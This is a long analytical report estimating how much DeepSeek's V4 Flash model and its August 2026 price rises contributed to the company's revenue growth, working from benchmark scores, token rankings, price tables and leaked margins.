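The difference of about four points between 82.7 and 79 could easily come from the harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. DeepSeek tested V4-Flash-0731 with its own harness at the highest reasoning setting. When it later ran V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with eight harness configurations, the scores ranged from 84.1 to 90.6, and DeepSeek's own harness in its simplest mode scored highest.

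V4-Flash-0731 was released on the last day of the seven months that the leaked revenue figure covers, so it can have contributed almost nothing to that sum. The retrained model was already available when articles in late August praised V4 Flash, but customers had spent nearly all of the money while the weaker preview was on sale. If V4 Flash drove the growth, it did so when V4 Pro was still clearly better at agent work.

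V4 Flash was ahead of the larger V4 Pro for only two weeks, until DeepSeek released the official version of Pro on 13 August. The new Pro scored 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* puts it at 53 on the Intelligence Index, behind ten other models, and V4-Flash-0731 at 52, two points above its score at release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52, at less than half of Flash's cost per task, so V4 Flash was not always the cheapest choice for its level of ability.

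### V4.1-Flash and the October update

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released on 10 September to replace V4 Flash, is a much larger model with a different architecture, despite its name. It has 552 billion parameters in its main part and another 196 billion in lookup tables, which store information about short sequences of tokens. Its files take up about 511 gigabytes, according to vLLM's guide, roughly three times the estimate for V4 Flash.

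DeepSeek made this larger model cheaper to run for agents by using less computation on input than on output. The network has 40 layers, and most input tokens pass through only the first 20. The first half produces the information about earlier text that the second half uses, so the model can skip most of the second half until it starts generating output. About 8 billion parameters are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

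On the sample workload, V4.1-Flash needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for the uncached input and the output, 28% fewer than V4 Flash. It needs more operations for each output token, 32 billion compared with 26 billion, so it uses less computing overall when a workload has much more uncached input than output, as agent workloads usually do.

The savings on cached text are larger. Only four layers compute their own long-range record, and the others share it. DeepSeek also stores the main entries in four bits instead of mostly eight. These changes cut the working KV cache to about a quarter the size of V4 Flash's.

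DeepSeek shrank the record on disk to about an eighth of its size by no longer keeping the recent-token entries there. It now holds them in ordinary server memory for a few minutes. If they are missing when a customer returns, the servers reprocess only the last 128 tokens, which gives an approximate result. DeepSeek found almost no loss of quality, though it warns that unusual inputs might still cause problems.

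From 14 September, DeepSeek also sent all V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charged for them at the cheaper model's rates, an arrangement due to last until it releases a V4.1-Pro. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* notes that this replaced the company's top model with a smaller one. Revenue after that date therefore cannot be used to tell whether customers prefer Flash or Pro.

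The latest version, V4.1-Flash-1017, came out on 17 October. DeepSeek calls it a "minor update" that finishes tasks faster and writes shorter answers, but didn't say by how much (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*). The update changes the weights but not the architecture. Shorter answers use fewer output tokens, so the same task can cost less to serve but also bring in less revenue.

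The table shows DeepSeek's own measurements of the Flash models across four releases. DeepSWE tests software engineering, Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a harder successor to version 2.1, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. A dash means the sources cited here give no score.

| Test | Preview, April | V4-Flash-0731 | V4.1-Flash, September | October update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 90.6 | – |
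| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 7.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | – | 54.4 | 74.2 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.1 | 89.9 | 90.9 | – |

The science scores barely moved, while the agent scores rose steeply. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, V4-Flash-0731 scored 82.7, about six points behind Claude Opus 5 at 89.1. On version 4.0, it scored 7.0 and Opus 5 scored 51.8. V4 Flash could do many routine agent jobs nearly as well as a leading model, but it failed at most of the hard ones.

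The October model has closed much of that gap. It scores 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, above the 39.9 that DeepSeek reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in September, and it beats Opus 5 on DeepSWE by 77 to 74. But Opus 5 leads on seven of the 11 benchmarks DeepSeek published with the update, and by almost 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since those comparisons. As of December 2026, V4.1-Flash is a capable and unusually cheap model for coding and office agents, but it is behind the best closed models, especially on work that needs expert knowledge.

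## Testing how much of the growth V4 Flash explains

DeepSeek's sales rose steeply after it released V4 Flash, and developers used the model more than almost any other. The case for crediting V4 Flash with the growth rests on those two facts, because no public figures break down the revenue by model. The Information did not mention V4 Flash in the summary that opens its August article. In September, The Information attributed the next jump in sales to a price rise and the continued popularity of DeepSeek's models in general.

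### V4 Flash's popularity

Most of the public evidence comes from two services. OpenRouter gives developers access to several hundred models through one API and publishes a weekly ranking by tokens. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with many models.

V4 Flash did well on both. Digital Today, citing India's NDTV Profit, reported that it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, with 4.63 trillion tokens, while the preview was still the only version. It came first again in the week from 27 July to 2 August with 7.22 trillion tokens, about 13% of everything OpenRouter processed, according to Wallstreetcn's *Over 7 Trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash Tops Global Weekly Usage* (2026). OpenClaw, a popular agent program, had made V4 Flash its default model three days after the April release, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, an online guide to the series.

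OpenCode reported that its users put 8 trillion tokens through V4 Flash in a single day, of which 5 trillion were free and 3 trillion came from customers of a paid plan called OpenCode Go. APPSO pointed out that OpenRouter handled only about 6.6 trillion tokens a day across all its models.

The timing of the revenue also fits, but part of the rise would probably have happened with any competent model, because demand was growing across the market. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and 56.8 trillion in the week to 2 August. If DeepSeek's sales had grown at the same rate, its run rate would have risen from the $12 million that Sacra estimates for the end of 2025 to about $126 million. The July run rate in Yang, Liu and Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO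 Plans* is three to four times as high, so DeepSeek apparently grew much faster than the market. The obvious explanation is its new models, of which V4 Flash was only one.

### What falls inside the seven months

Much of the enthusiasm for V4 Flash came too late to affect the 475 million yuan, which DeepSeek had earned by the end of July. Wallstreetcn dates the 8-trillion-token day to 1 August, one day after V4-Flash-0731 came out.

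The praise that followed was mostly for the retrained model. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, wrote on release day that it might be the best value for its intelligence then available. APPSO reported that Artificial Analysis spent about $72 running its full set of tests on the new V4 Flash and about $3,753 on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored six points higher. Shen (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'*, adds that usage and new subscriptions at OpenCode both rose about 30% after the launch. In the week of 3 to 9 August, V4-Flash-0731 led OpenRouter's ranking with 9.39 trillion tokens, up 302% from the previous week, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026).

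Use also fell after the August peak. From 31 August to 9 September, OpenCode recorded between 3.1 and 4.8 trillion tokens a day for all DeepSeek models combined, roughly half the 1 August figure. Use rose again only with V4.1-Flash.

The preview, which was on sale while DeepSeek earned the money, was itself popular. When Wallstreetcn published its report on 5 August, the preview led OpenRouter's ranking with 6.92 trillion tokens a week, twice as many as the new version. But Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 had led in the week of 20 to 26 July, with 10.5 trillion.

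### Existing customers and V4 Pro

Some of the preview's traffic came from existing customers, whom DeepSeek had moved to V4 Flash automatically. Their spending counts as V4 Flash revenue, but the model didn't attract it.

The two invented sales paths used earlier to reconcile the leaks give a rough size for this business. If existing customers kept spending 6 million yuan a month, as in the path that jumps after April, they would account for about 4% of sales from May to July. At 34 million a month, the April figure in the steady path, they would account for 25%. Rerouting therefore makes V4 Flash look somewhat more successful than it was, but it can't explain most of the increase.

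V4 Pro is a stronger alternative explanation for the growth, because its higher prices brought in more revenue for the same amount of text. The percentage rises that 智东西 lists for August imply that V4 Flash previously cost 0.02 yuan per million tokens for cached input, 1 yuan for uncached input and 2 yuan for output, while V4 Pro cost 0.025, 3 and 6 yuan. At those prices, the sample workload of 95 million cached input tokens, 5 million uncached input tokens and 1 million output tokens cost 8.9 yuan on V4 Flash and 23.4 yuan on V4 Pro, 2.6 times as much.

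In the OpenRouter ranking of 5 August, the V4 Flash preview processed 6.92 trillion tokens and V4 Pro processed 2.97 trillion, or 30% of the total for the two models. If customers used both models in the proportions of the sample workload, and DeepSeek served the same share of each, V4 Pro would have earned 53% of DeepSeek's revenue from the two. OpenCode's users favoured the cheaper V4 Flash much more strongly, putting 93 trillion tokens through it and 5.5 trillion through V4 Pro between 31 August and 25 October. At the earlier prices, that mix would give V4 Pro about 13% of the revenue.

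V4 Flash's share of the series' revenue could be anywhere from slightly under half to nearly nine tenths, depending on whether DeepSeek's direct customers behave more like OpenRouter's or OpenCode's. DonanımHaber's claim that V4 Flash was partly responsible for the growth is very likely true. It is plausible that V4 Flash brought in most of the new revenue, but no published figure establishes this.

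### Tokens that other companies sell

DeepSeek was not necessarily paid for the tokens in these rankings. When a customer chooses V4 Flash on OpenRouter, the request may go to another company that runs the open weights.

Outside companies handled most of the OpenRouter traffic for two comparable models. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* reports that they processed about 75% of the tokens for GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in the 24 hours before 16 September. For V4 Pro the share was about 70%. EconoTimes attributes both figures to OpenRouter but does not say who compiled them, and its article appeared almost two months after that date.

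The V4 Pro figure looks like the closer parallel, but its outside share was probably raised by a change DeepSeek made two days before that date. DeepSeek had begun sending V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, so customers who wanted the real V4 Pro had to buy it from another company. GLM-5 doesn't have that problem, although a single day is weak evidence for either model. Neither percentage can simply be applied to V4 Flash between April and July.

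OpenCode's 3 trillion paid tokens are also hard to convert into an estimate of DeepSeek's revenue. OpenCode Go costs a flat $10 a month and has usage limits, according to Amplifying, so customers pay OpenCode and not DeepSeek. Docker's *OpenCode Go* says the plan serves models from endpoints around the world, which need not belong to DeepSeek. Command Code, another coding tool, spreads requests for open models across several providers and lists their average price, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

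OpenCode cut the plan's limits on DeepSeek models within hours of the August price rise, so it probably bought some of its capacity from DeepSeek or from hosts that followed DeepSeek's prices. The 5 trillion free tokens earned DeepSeek money only if OpenCode or a sponsor paid for them.

Some hosts undercut DeepSeek, but not for customers who use a lot of cached input. Doubleword lists V4-Flash-0731 at $0.09 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.18 for output, about a third below DeepSeek's prices before August. But it charges $0.02 for cached input, while DeepSeek charged about $0.003. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists the same $0.02 price for the preview.

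At these prices, Doubleword is more expensive than DeepSeek for agents. The sample workload would cost about $2.53 at Doubleword and $1.32 at DeepSeek. But a customer with 50 million cached input tokens, 50 million uncached input tokens and 5 million output tokens would pay $6.40 at Doubleword and about $9.08 at DeepSeek. If other hosts priced cached text similarly, customers sending mostly new text had a reason to leave DeepSeek, while those running agents that kept rereading the same text had a reason to stay. DeepSeek would then have kept the traffic that brings in the least revenue per token.

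### From tokens to money

If DeepSeek was paid for all 8 trillion V4 Flash tokens that OpenCode reported for 1 August, and they had the same proportions as the sample workload, it received about 0.7 million yuan, or $105,000, for that day's use. The sample workload contains 101 million tokens and costs 8.9 yuan, so 8 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 79,000 workloads.

That is less than a third of the 2.2 million yuan DeepSeek earned on an average day in the first seven months, and about a tenth of a day's sales at a run rate of $400 million. The 3 trillion tokens from the paid plan alone would have earned about 0.26 million yuan. First place on OpenRouter was worth even less per day, since the 7.22 trillion tokens in the week to 2 August would have earned about 0.64 million yuan in total.

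Developers liked the model for the same reason. Shen quotes one who ran V4-Flash-0731 on difficult tasks all day for $0.31 and had previously paid $35 for similar work with Kimi K3 and similarly priced models. Because such customers pay so little, DeepSeek needs a great many of them.

The calculation can also run backwards, from money to tokens. Suppose V4 Flash earned the entire 475 million yuan between 24 April and 31 July, a period of 99 days:

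- 475 million yuan ÷ 8.9 yuan = 53.4 million workloads
- 53.4 million × 101 million tokens = 5,390 trillion tokens
- 5,390 trillion ÷ 99 days = about 54 trillion tokens a day

This credits V4 Flash with revenue that DeepSeek earned before the model existed, but the simplification makes little difference. Counting only the May, June and July sales in the two invented paths, and spreading them over those 92 days, gives 50 to 56 trillion tokens a day.

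Fifty-four trillion tokens a day is nearly seven times what OpenRouter handled for all models in late July. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter at 3 trillion tokens a day. This seems high, since the three DeepSeek models in the top ten on 5 August total only about 1.9 trillion a day. Even 3 trillion a day for all 99 days would have earned only about 26 million yuan, roughly 5% of the total. If V4 Flash produced most of the revenue, nearly all of it must have come from customers who buy directly from DeepSeek, whom public rankings do not cover.

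DeepSeek has since reached volumes on that scale. It reported that users of its agent software, DeepSeek Harness, used about 92 trillion tokens a day on its official API in early November, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. But the software did not exist until 13 August, and the whole market had grown by November. OpenRouter's weekly volume reached 250 trillion tokens in late November, more than four times the late July figure. Dividing 92 trillion by the same factor gives about 21 trillion a day. The comparison is rough because the Harness figure excludes customers who use other software, but it suggests that an average of 54 trillion a day from April to July is too high.

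Either V4 Flash did not earn all the revenue or its customers sent much more uncached input than the sample workload assumes. If half the input were cached and there were 5 million output tokens for every 100 million input tokens, the charge would be 61 yuan instead of 8.9, and earning 475 million yuan would take only about 8 trillion tokens a day.

### How the cached share changes the estimate

The difference between 54 trillion and 8 trillion comes almost entirely from the cached share. At the prices before August, 100 million input tokens and the output that goes with them cost

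100 − 98*c* + 2*m* yuan,

where *c* is the share of input that is cached, from 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of output tokens in millions. The sample workload has *c* = 0.95 and *m* = 1. Each percentage point of caching takes 0.98 yuan off the bill. That hardly matters when the bill is 61 yuan, but it matters a great deal when the bill is 8.9. If the cached share falls from 95% to 94%, revenue from the same input and output rises by 11%.

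The table applies the formula to several mixes. It assumes that DeepSeek is paid its full price for every token.

| Cached share of input | Output per 100 million input tokens | Earned by 8 trillion tokens (million yuan) | Tokens a day needed to earn 475 million yuan in 99 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 million | 0.55 | 70 trillion |
| 95% (sample workload) | 1 million | 0.70 | 54 trillion |
| 94% | 1 million | 0.78 | 49 trillion |
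| 73% | 1 million | 2.4 | 16 trillion |
| 50% | 1 million | 4.2 | 9 trillion |
| 95% | 5 million | 1.3 | 30 trillion |
| 50% | 5 million | 4.6 | 8 trillion |

Three of these cached shares come from real use of OpenCode. OpenCode's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash* gives 73% for one small listing of the preview, where sessions averaged 877,000 tokens. OpenCode's *deepseek-v4-flash-dsv4-flash-final-rnaovd* gives 94% for another listing in July and August, where they averaged 5.5 million. As one would expect, the cached share is higher for the longer sessions. The 97% is from OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026) for early November. The token totals beside it match those of Meta's Muse Spark, so the figure describes coding agents in general, not DeepSeek's customers.

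Revenue per token therefore varies by a factor of three in real figures for the same model in the same program. Both V4 Flash listings are small, and neither covers the companies that buy directly from DeepSeek. A firm that classifies customer emails or translates documents may send mostly fresh text, using far fewer tokens than a coding agent but paying much more for each.

The average probably also changed during the year. OpenRouter found that agents sent 79% of the tokens on its platform by November, up from 19% in December 2025. As agents send a larger share of tokens, token counts can rise much faster than revenue. If customers move from the half-cached mix to the sample workload while token counts rise tenfold, revenue less than doubles.

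Estimating DeepSeek's revenue from token counts requires each model's totals for cached input, uncached input and output, excluding tokens served by other hosts. DeepSeek has not published these totals for April to July.

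## Separating price rises from heavier use

DeepSeek cut its prices in the spring of 2026, raised them sharply in August and lowered some again in September. It earned the 475 million yuan before the August increase, but The Information reported the $1 billion run rate afterwards. Heavier use must therefore explain most of the growth up to July, while higher prices may explain most of the later jump.

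### Prices from April to November 2026

The table gives DeepSeek's prices in yuan per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of the sample workload of 95 million cached input tokens, 5 million uncached input tokens and 1 million output tokens. Both launch prices for cached input and V4 Pro's launch price for uncached input are inferred from the size of later cuts.

| In force (2026) | Model | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Sample workload (yuan) |
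|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 24 April | V4 Flash | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Launch, 24 April | V4 Pro | 1 | 12 | 24 | 179 |
| Late April to 16 August | V4 Flash | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Late April to 16 August | V4 Pro | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 23.4 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | V4 Flash | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 16.75 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | V4 Pro | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 50.25 |
| From 17 August, peak | V4 Flash | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 33.5 |
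| From 17 August, peak | V4 Pro | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 100.5 |
| From September, off-peak | V4.1-Flash | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 10.9 |
| From September, peak | V4.1-Flash | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | 21.8 |

The launch prices lasted only a few days. DeepSeek cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its launch level and took a further 75% off all V4 Pro prices. TechBriefly (2026) dates the announcement to the Saturday after the launch, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026) dates it to the Monday. *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek moved the end of the V4 Pro discount from 5 May to 31 May.

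On 23 May DeepSeek made the discount permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by Digital Pakistan. This widely reported cut didn't lower customers' bills, because they had already been paying the discounted price for about four weeks.

The next announced price rise never took effect in its original form. On 29 June, DeepSeek emailed API customers that it would double V4 prices during Beijing office hours (9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00) and leave them unchanged at other times, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. The Standard's *Deepseeks API to see significant price hike in near future* later reported that DeepSeek had introduced time-of-day pricing in mid-July. But in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, the newsletter writer karozieminski (2026) found the policy still listed on the official price page on 5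 August as one that DeepSeek "will soon adopt". 智东西 also describes August as the first time that DeepSeek charged separate peak and off-peak rates.

On 6 August DeepSeek warned customers of a large general price increase. A week later, DeepSeek (2026) announced the new scheme, to take effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August (midnight on 17 August in Beijing). Chen and Woo (2026) reported in *DeepSeek raises API pricing for its V4 models* that the increases ranged from 50% to 1,100%. The smallest was for uncached input at off-peak hours, and the largest was for V4 Pro's cached input at peak hours, which went from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) and TechNode give the same new rates as 智东西.

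Off-peak rates are half of peak rates, but APIYI (2026), a reseller, pointed out that they were still higher than the old prices. The June plan would have applied peak rates every day, but DeepSeek's price page from early September limits them to 35 of the 168 hours in a week, all between Monday and Friday.

V4.1-Flash partly reversed the increase. At off-peak hours, its input prices are the same as V4 Flash's before August, but output costs twice as much, according to TechNode (2026). The sample workload costs 22% more than it did on V4 Flash before the August rise and 35% less than just after it. In the launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) attributed the lower prices to a more efficient design that "lets us serve more users at a lower cost".

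DeepSeek seems never to have carried out the plan, announced in the same notice, to reroute V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash on 14 September. The cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) writes that DeepSeek changed its mind before the deadline and kept V4 Pro. The plan therefore can't explain why outside companies handled so much of OpenRouter's V4 Pro traffic in mid-September.

V4.1-Flash's prices had not changed by 19 October, when Yotta Labs compared them with a rival's. They were still the same in late November, when 凤凰网科技 checked the cost display in DeepSeek's chatbot against the official list.

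### The January to July total came before the rise

The Information reported that DeepSeek earned 475 million yuan over seven months. The August price rise cannot have added to that total because it came 17 days after the period ended. The peak prices announced in June cannot have added to it either, because DeepSeek had still not started charging them by 5 August.

V4 prices stayed the same from late April to mid-August, so any growth in V4 revenue during May, June and July must have come from heavier use or from customers choosing V4 Pro over V4 Flash. The sample workload cost only 2.6 times as much on V4 Pro, while average monthly revenue was about seventeen times its 2025 level, so most of that increase must have come from heavier use.

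After the April cuts, DeepSeek also needed more use to earn the same amount. At launch prices, a customer running the sample workload on V4 Flash would have paid almost three times as much. Low prices probably helped attract customers, but each brought in less revenue.

### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek's stated reasons concern the load on its servers. According to Jiang, the June email referred to "better distribution of resources" and more stable service. Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that the company said in August it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Lower off-peak prices encourage customers to move non-urgent work to quieter hours.

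When DeepSeek launched V4, it said that V4 Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4 Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once large systems built from Huawei's Ascend 950 chips became available in the second half of 2026. The price instead fell in the spring and rose in August. DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made the permanent cut possible. Its limits on simultaneous requests, 500 per account for V4 Pro and 2,500 for V4 Flash, also suggest that Pro capacity was scarcer.

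The Chinese publication 大模型之家 (2026) argued in *DeepSeek V4 Flash低价斩杀线背后* that low prices had caused a rush to V4-Flash-0731 that overloaded DeepSeek's servers at busy times, before the company had finished building its own data centres. This is plausible, but the article gives no server data. It cites only V4 Flash's weekly total on OpenRouter, which was probably a small part of DeepSeek's traffic.

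The shortage was also partly DeepSeek's own choice, since it could have served more customers by training less. 张 relays that the company uses more than 70% of its computing capacity to train new models and the rest to serve existing ones. According to the same account, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's smaller models ran smoothly on gaming graphics chips in internal tests. Serving customers on those chips would leave more high-end chips for training.

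Asia Tech Review's *DeepSeek enters a new era of raised ambition and higher prices* instead argues that DeepSeek raised prices because charging so little made less sense once it had taken money from outside investors and had to think about growth and revenue. Although Liang told investors that increasing revenue was not a priority, DeepSeek did not need higher prices to cover the direct cost of its requests, because the API's gross margin was already 82.9% before the rise.

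The June plan seems meant to spread demand, because it raised prices only at busy times. The August rise also nearly doubled the cost of the sample workload on nights and weekends, which could mean that capacity was short around the clock or that DeepSeek wanted more revenue. The September cut fits a shortage somewhat better than a wish for more revenue, because DeepSeek lowered prices within weeks, once it had a model that was cheaper to run. Competition may also have contributed to the cut.

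### The $1 billion run rate

On 24 September The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek's run rate had reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million "a few months ago". According to 张, Liang gave the figure himself at a recent meeting with investors, who had to follow strict confidentiality rules.

A run rate of $1 billion means sales of about $83 million a month, or roughly 560 million yuan at 6.72 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, DeepSeek would have been earning more in a month than it had earned from January to July.

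Liang was in a position to know the figure, but he was also trying to raise 50 billion yuan from investors and may have chosen a favourable period to annualise. Reuters does not appear to have confirmed the number. 张 and The News International's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026) both rely on The Information's report.

The accounts differ slightly on what caused the growth. The Information credited both the price rise and the continued popularity of DeepSeek's models. 张 called the price rise one important factor, while The News International wrote that the rise had "largely catalyzed" the growth. None of them estimates how much each factor contributed.

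Liang also told investors that the price rise had not driven customers away and that demand was still strong. Use could have fallen even if no customer left, because a company can keep its DeepSeek account and send some of its work elsewhere. The fall in OpenCode's DeepSeek traffic after 1 August is weak evidence of this, because many of the August tokens were free and OpenCode had since tightened its limits.

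According to both retellings, DeepSeek had raised prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times. This range closely matches output prices, which rose to 2.25 times their old level off-peak and 4.5 times at peak for both models. Uncached input rose less, to between 1.5 and 3 times its old price, while V4 Pro's cached input rose more, to between 6 and 12 times.

### Splitting the doubling into price and use

Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in price gives the growth in use. If DeepSeek's revenue run rate started between $400 million and $500 million, the range reported in July, it grew to 2 to 2.5 times that level. The price of the sample workload on V4 Flash rose from 8.9 yuan to 16.75 off-peak (1.9 times) and 33.5 at peak (3.8 times).

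The result depends heavily on how much of the work ran during peak hours. The table assumes that all usage was of V4 Flash and had the same proportions as the sample workload.

| Share of use at peak hours | Price compared with July | Change in use from a $500 million start | Change in use from a $400 million start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 times | +6% | +33% |
| 21% (evenly spread over the week) | 2.3 times | −12% | +10% |
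| Half | 2.8 times | −29% | −11% |
| All | 3.8 times | −47% | −34% |

If use was spread evenly over the week and did not change, the price rise alone would have taken a $400 million run rate to about $910 million, or a $500 million run rate to about $1.14 billion. So if use was spread evenly, higher prices explain nearly all of the doubling, and total use was roughly flat. If more than a third of the work ran at peak hours, use must have fallen, whichever starting run rate is correct.

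DeepSeek has not published the share of its traffic at peak hours. Those hours cover most of the Chinese working day but fall overnight in New York, so American companies can pay the cheaper rate during normal office hours. Peak hours also cover the morning in Copenhagen, according to karozieminski's conversion of the June plan, which used the same hours. Many agent tasks can also run overnight without anyone waiting for them. The peak share therefore depends on where DeepSeek's customers are and how easily they can reschedule their work.

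Customers who pay in dollars faced a slightly larger increase. At dollar prices, the sample workload cost about $1.25 before 17 August and $2.43 off-peak afterwards, or 1.95 times as much. This difference is too small to change the overall result.

### Model mix and the date of the run rate

The estimate also depends on what customers sent, which model they used and when DeepSeek measured its sales. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with use spread evenly over the week in every case. The mostly fresh workload has 50 million cached and 50 million uncached input tokens, plus 5 million output tokens.

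| Assumption | Price compared with July | Change in use from a $500 million start | Change in use from a $400 million start |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, sample workload | 2.3 times | −12% | +10% |
| V4 Flash, mostly fresh workload | 2.0 times | +1% | +26% |
| V4 Pro, sample workload | 2.6 times | −23% | −4% |
| V4 Flash in July, V4.1-Flash in September | 1.5 times | +35% | +69% |

The price effect is larger for V4 Pro because its cached input price rose most steeply. On this workload, revenue from customers who used only V4 Pro would have grown by more than 2.5 times unless they cut their use. Customers who switched from V4 Flash to the new V4 Pro could also have raised DeepSeek's revenue without sending more text, because the sample workload cost three times as much on V4 Pro as on V4 Flash after the August price rise.

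The date of the sales behind Liang's run rate matters even more. If he used sales from late August or the first days of September, the full August price rise applied. If he used sales after V4.1-Flash arrived, prices were lower and use must have grown substantially to reach $1 billion. A figure for the whole of August would fall between these cases, because the new prices applied for only 15 of its 31 days. Use would then have had to be 24% to 55% higher than in July, assuming it was even through the month.

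Sacra estimates a run rate of $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. If the August estimate covered the whole month, use would have fallen by about 31% from July and then recovered very quickly, because half a month of higher prices should have raised revenue by far more than 11%. Sacra may have assigned reported figures to particular months, so its series is not enough to establish the date.

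The calculation shows only the net change in use, which may have risen and then fallen between the two measurements. V4-Flash-0731 became very popular in early August, while the old prices still applied, and the price rise could then have reduced its use.

The starting point is uncertain too. If the July run rate came from a short, favourable period, a typical month's sales may have been lower, and heavier use would then account for more of the growth. A similarly favourable period in September would have the opposite effect. It is therefore plausible that higher prices drove most of the doubling, especially if the $1 billion predates V4.1-Flash, but the published figures don't establish it.

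### Revenue since September

No newer run rate appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the $1 billion figure is a poor guide to later months. If that figure reflected V4 Flash's August prices and all of that use then moved to V4.1-Flash, the run rate would have fallen to about $650 million for the same amount of use. Use would have had to grow by about 54% to keep the run rate at $1 billion. The drop would be smaller if many customers stayed with V4 Pro.

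By November, users of DeepSeek Harness were using 92 trillion tokens a day. At V4.1-Flash's prices, and with the same proportions as the sample workload, those tokens would be worth about $540 million a year off-peak, or $650 million if use were spread evenly over the week. Both estimates would be lower if DeepSeek charged less than full price for any of the tokens, but they also exclude customers who use other software. A run rate near $1 billion was therefore still plausible in November despite the lower prices.

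## Working from revenue down to the loss

DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in seven months, even though it kept most of what its API customers paid. Those totals and the two gross margins were leaked. The amounts in between are calculated, and some depend on assumptions about how the company categorized certain items.

### What the two gross margins imply

DeepSeek's overall gross margin was 44.6%, so its revenue of 475 million yuan left about 212 million after direct costs of about 263 million. The API margin was 82.9%, so each yuan of API sales had direct costs of about 0.17 yuan.

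If all the revenue came from the API, serving those customers cost 81 million yuan (475 million × 0.171), and DeepSeek's other 182 million yuan of direct costs brought in almost no revenue.

This result doesn't depend on the API's exact share of revenue. If the API earned only 90% of the total, direct costs outside the API would be about 190 million yuan, against sales of 47.5 million. For the rest of the business to break even at an overall margin of 44.6%, the API would have to make up only about 54% of revenue, which contradicts 张's secondhand report that nearly all revenue comes from the API.

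The free chatbot is the most plausible source of the extra cost, because it uses chips but brings in no revenue. Over seven months, 182 million yuan comes to 26 million a month, or about 0.20 yuan for each of the chatbot's roughly 130 million monthly users. The chatbot turn itemised in November would have cost 0.0215 yuan at API prices, and perhaps 0.0037 yuan to serve if the API margin applied. At that cost, 0.20 yuan pays for about 54 such turns a month, or nearly two a day. That level of use is believable, but the estimate combines a January-to-July margin with an October user count and November prices.

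The chatbot explanation is an inference. DeepSeek may have included standby servers or technical support in its direct costs. Some companies also count the cost of free users as marketing, which doesn't affect gross margin. If DeepSeek does the same, the 182 million yuan would need another explanation. If the chatbot does explain the full amount, free users accounted for 69% of DeepSeek's serving costs and paying customers for 31%, which would have been a strong financial reason for the limits DeepSeek placed on free use in November.

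### The theoretical 545% profit of 2025

DeepSeek has published one estimate of its profitability, on 1 March 2025. It covered 24 hours at the end of February, when the company was running the earlier models V3 and R1. 智东西 (2025) reported a daily cost of $87,072 against theoretical revenue of $562,027. The cost assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. At that rate, the daily cost implies that about 1,800 chips were serving users on average.

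The theoretical profit was $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Dividing the same profit by revenue gives a gross margin of 84.5%. The leaked API margin of 82.9% is equivalent to a profit of about 485% of the cost. The 2025 estimate and the 2026 leak therefore show similar profitability, although 545% is a share of cost and 82.9% is a share of revenue.

The token counts in The Decoder and the R1 prices in Analytics Vidhya are enough to reconstruct the theoretical revenue.

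| Part of one day's traffic | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million tokens | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Uncached input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

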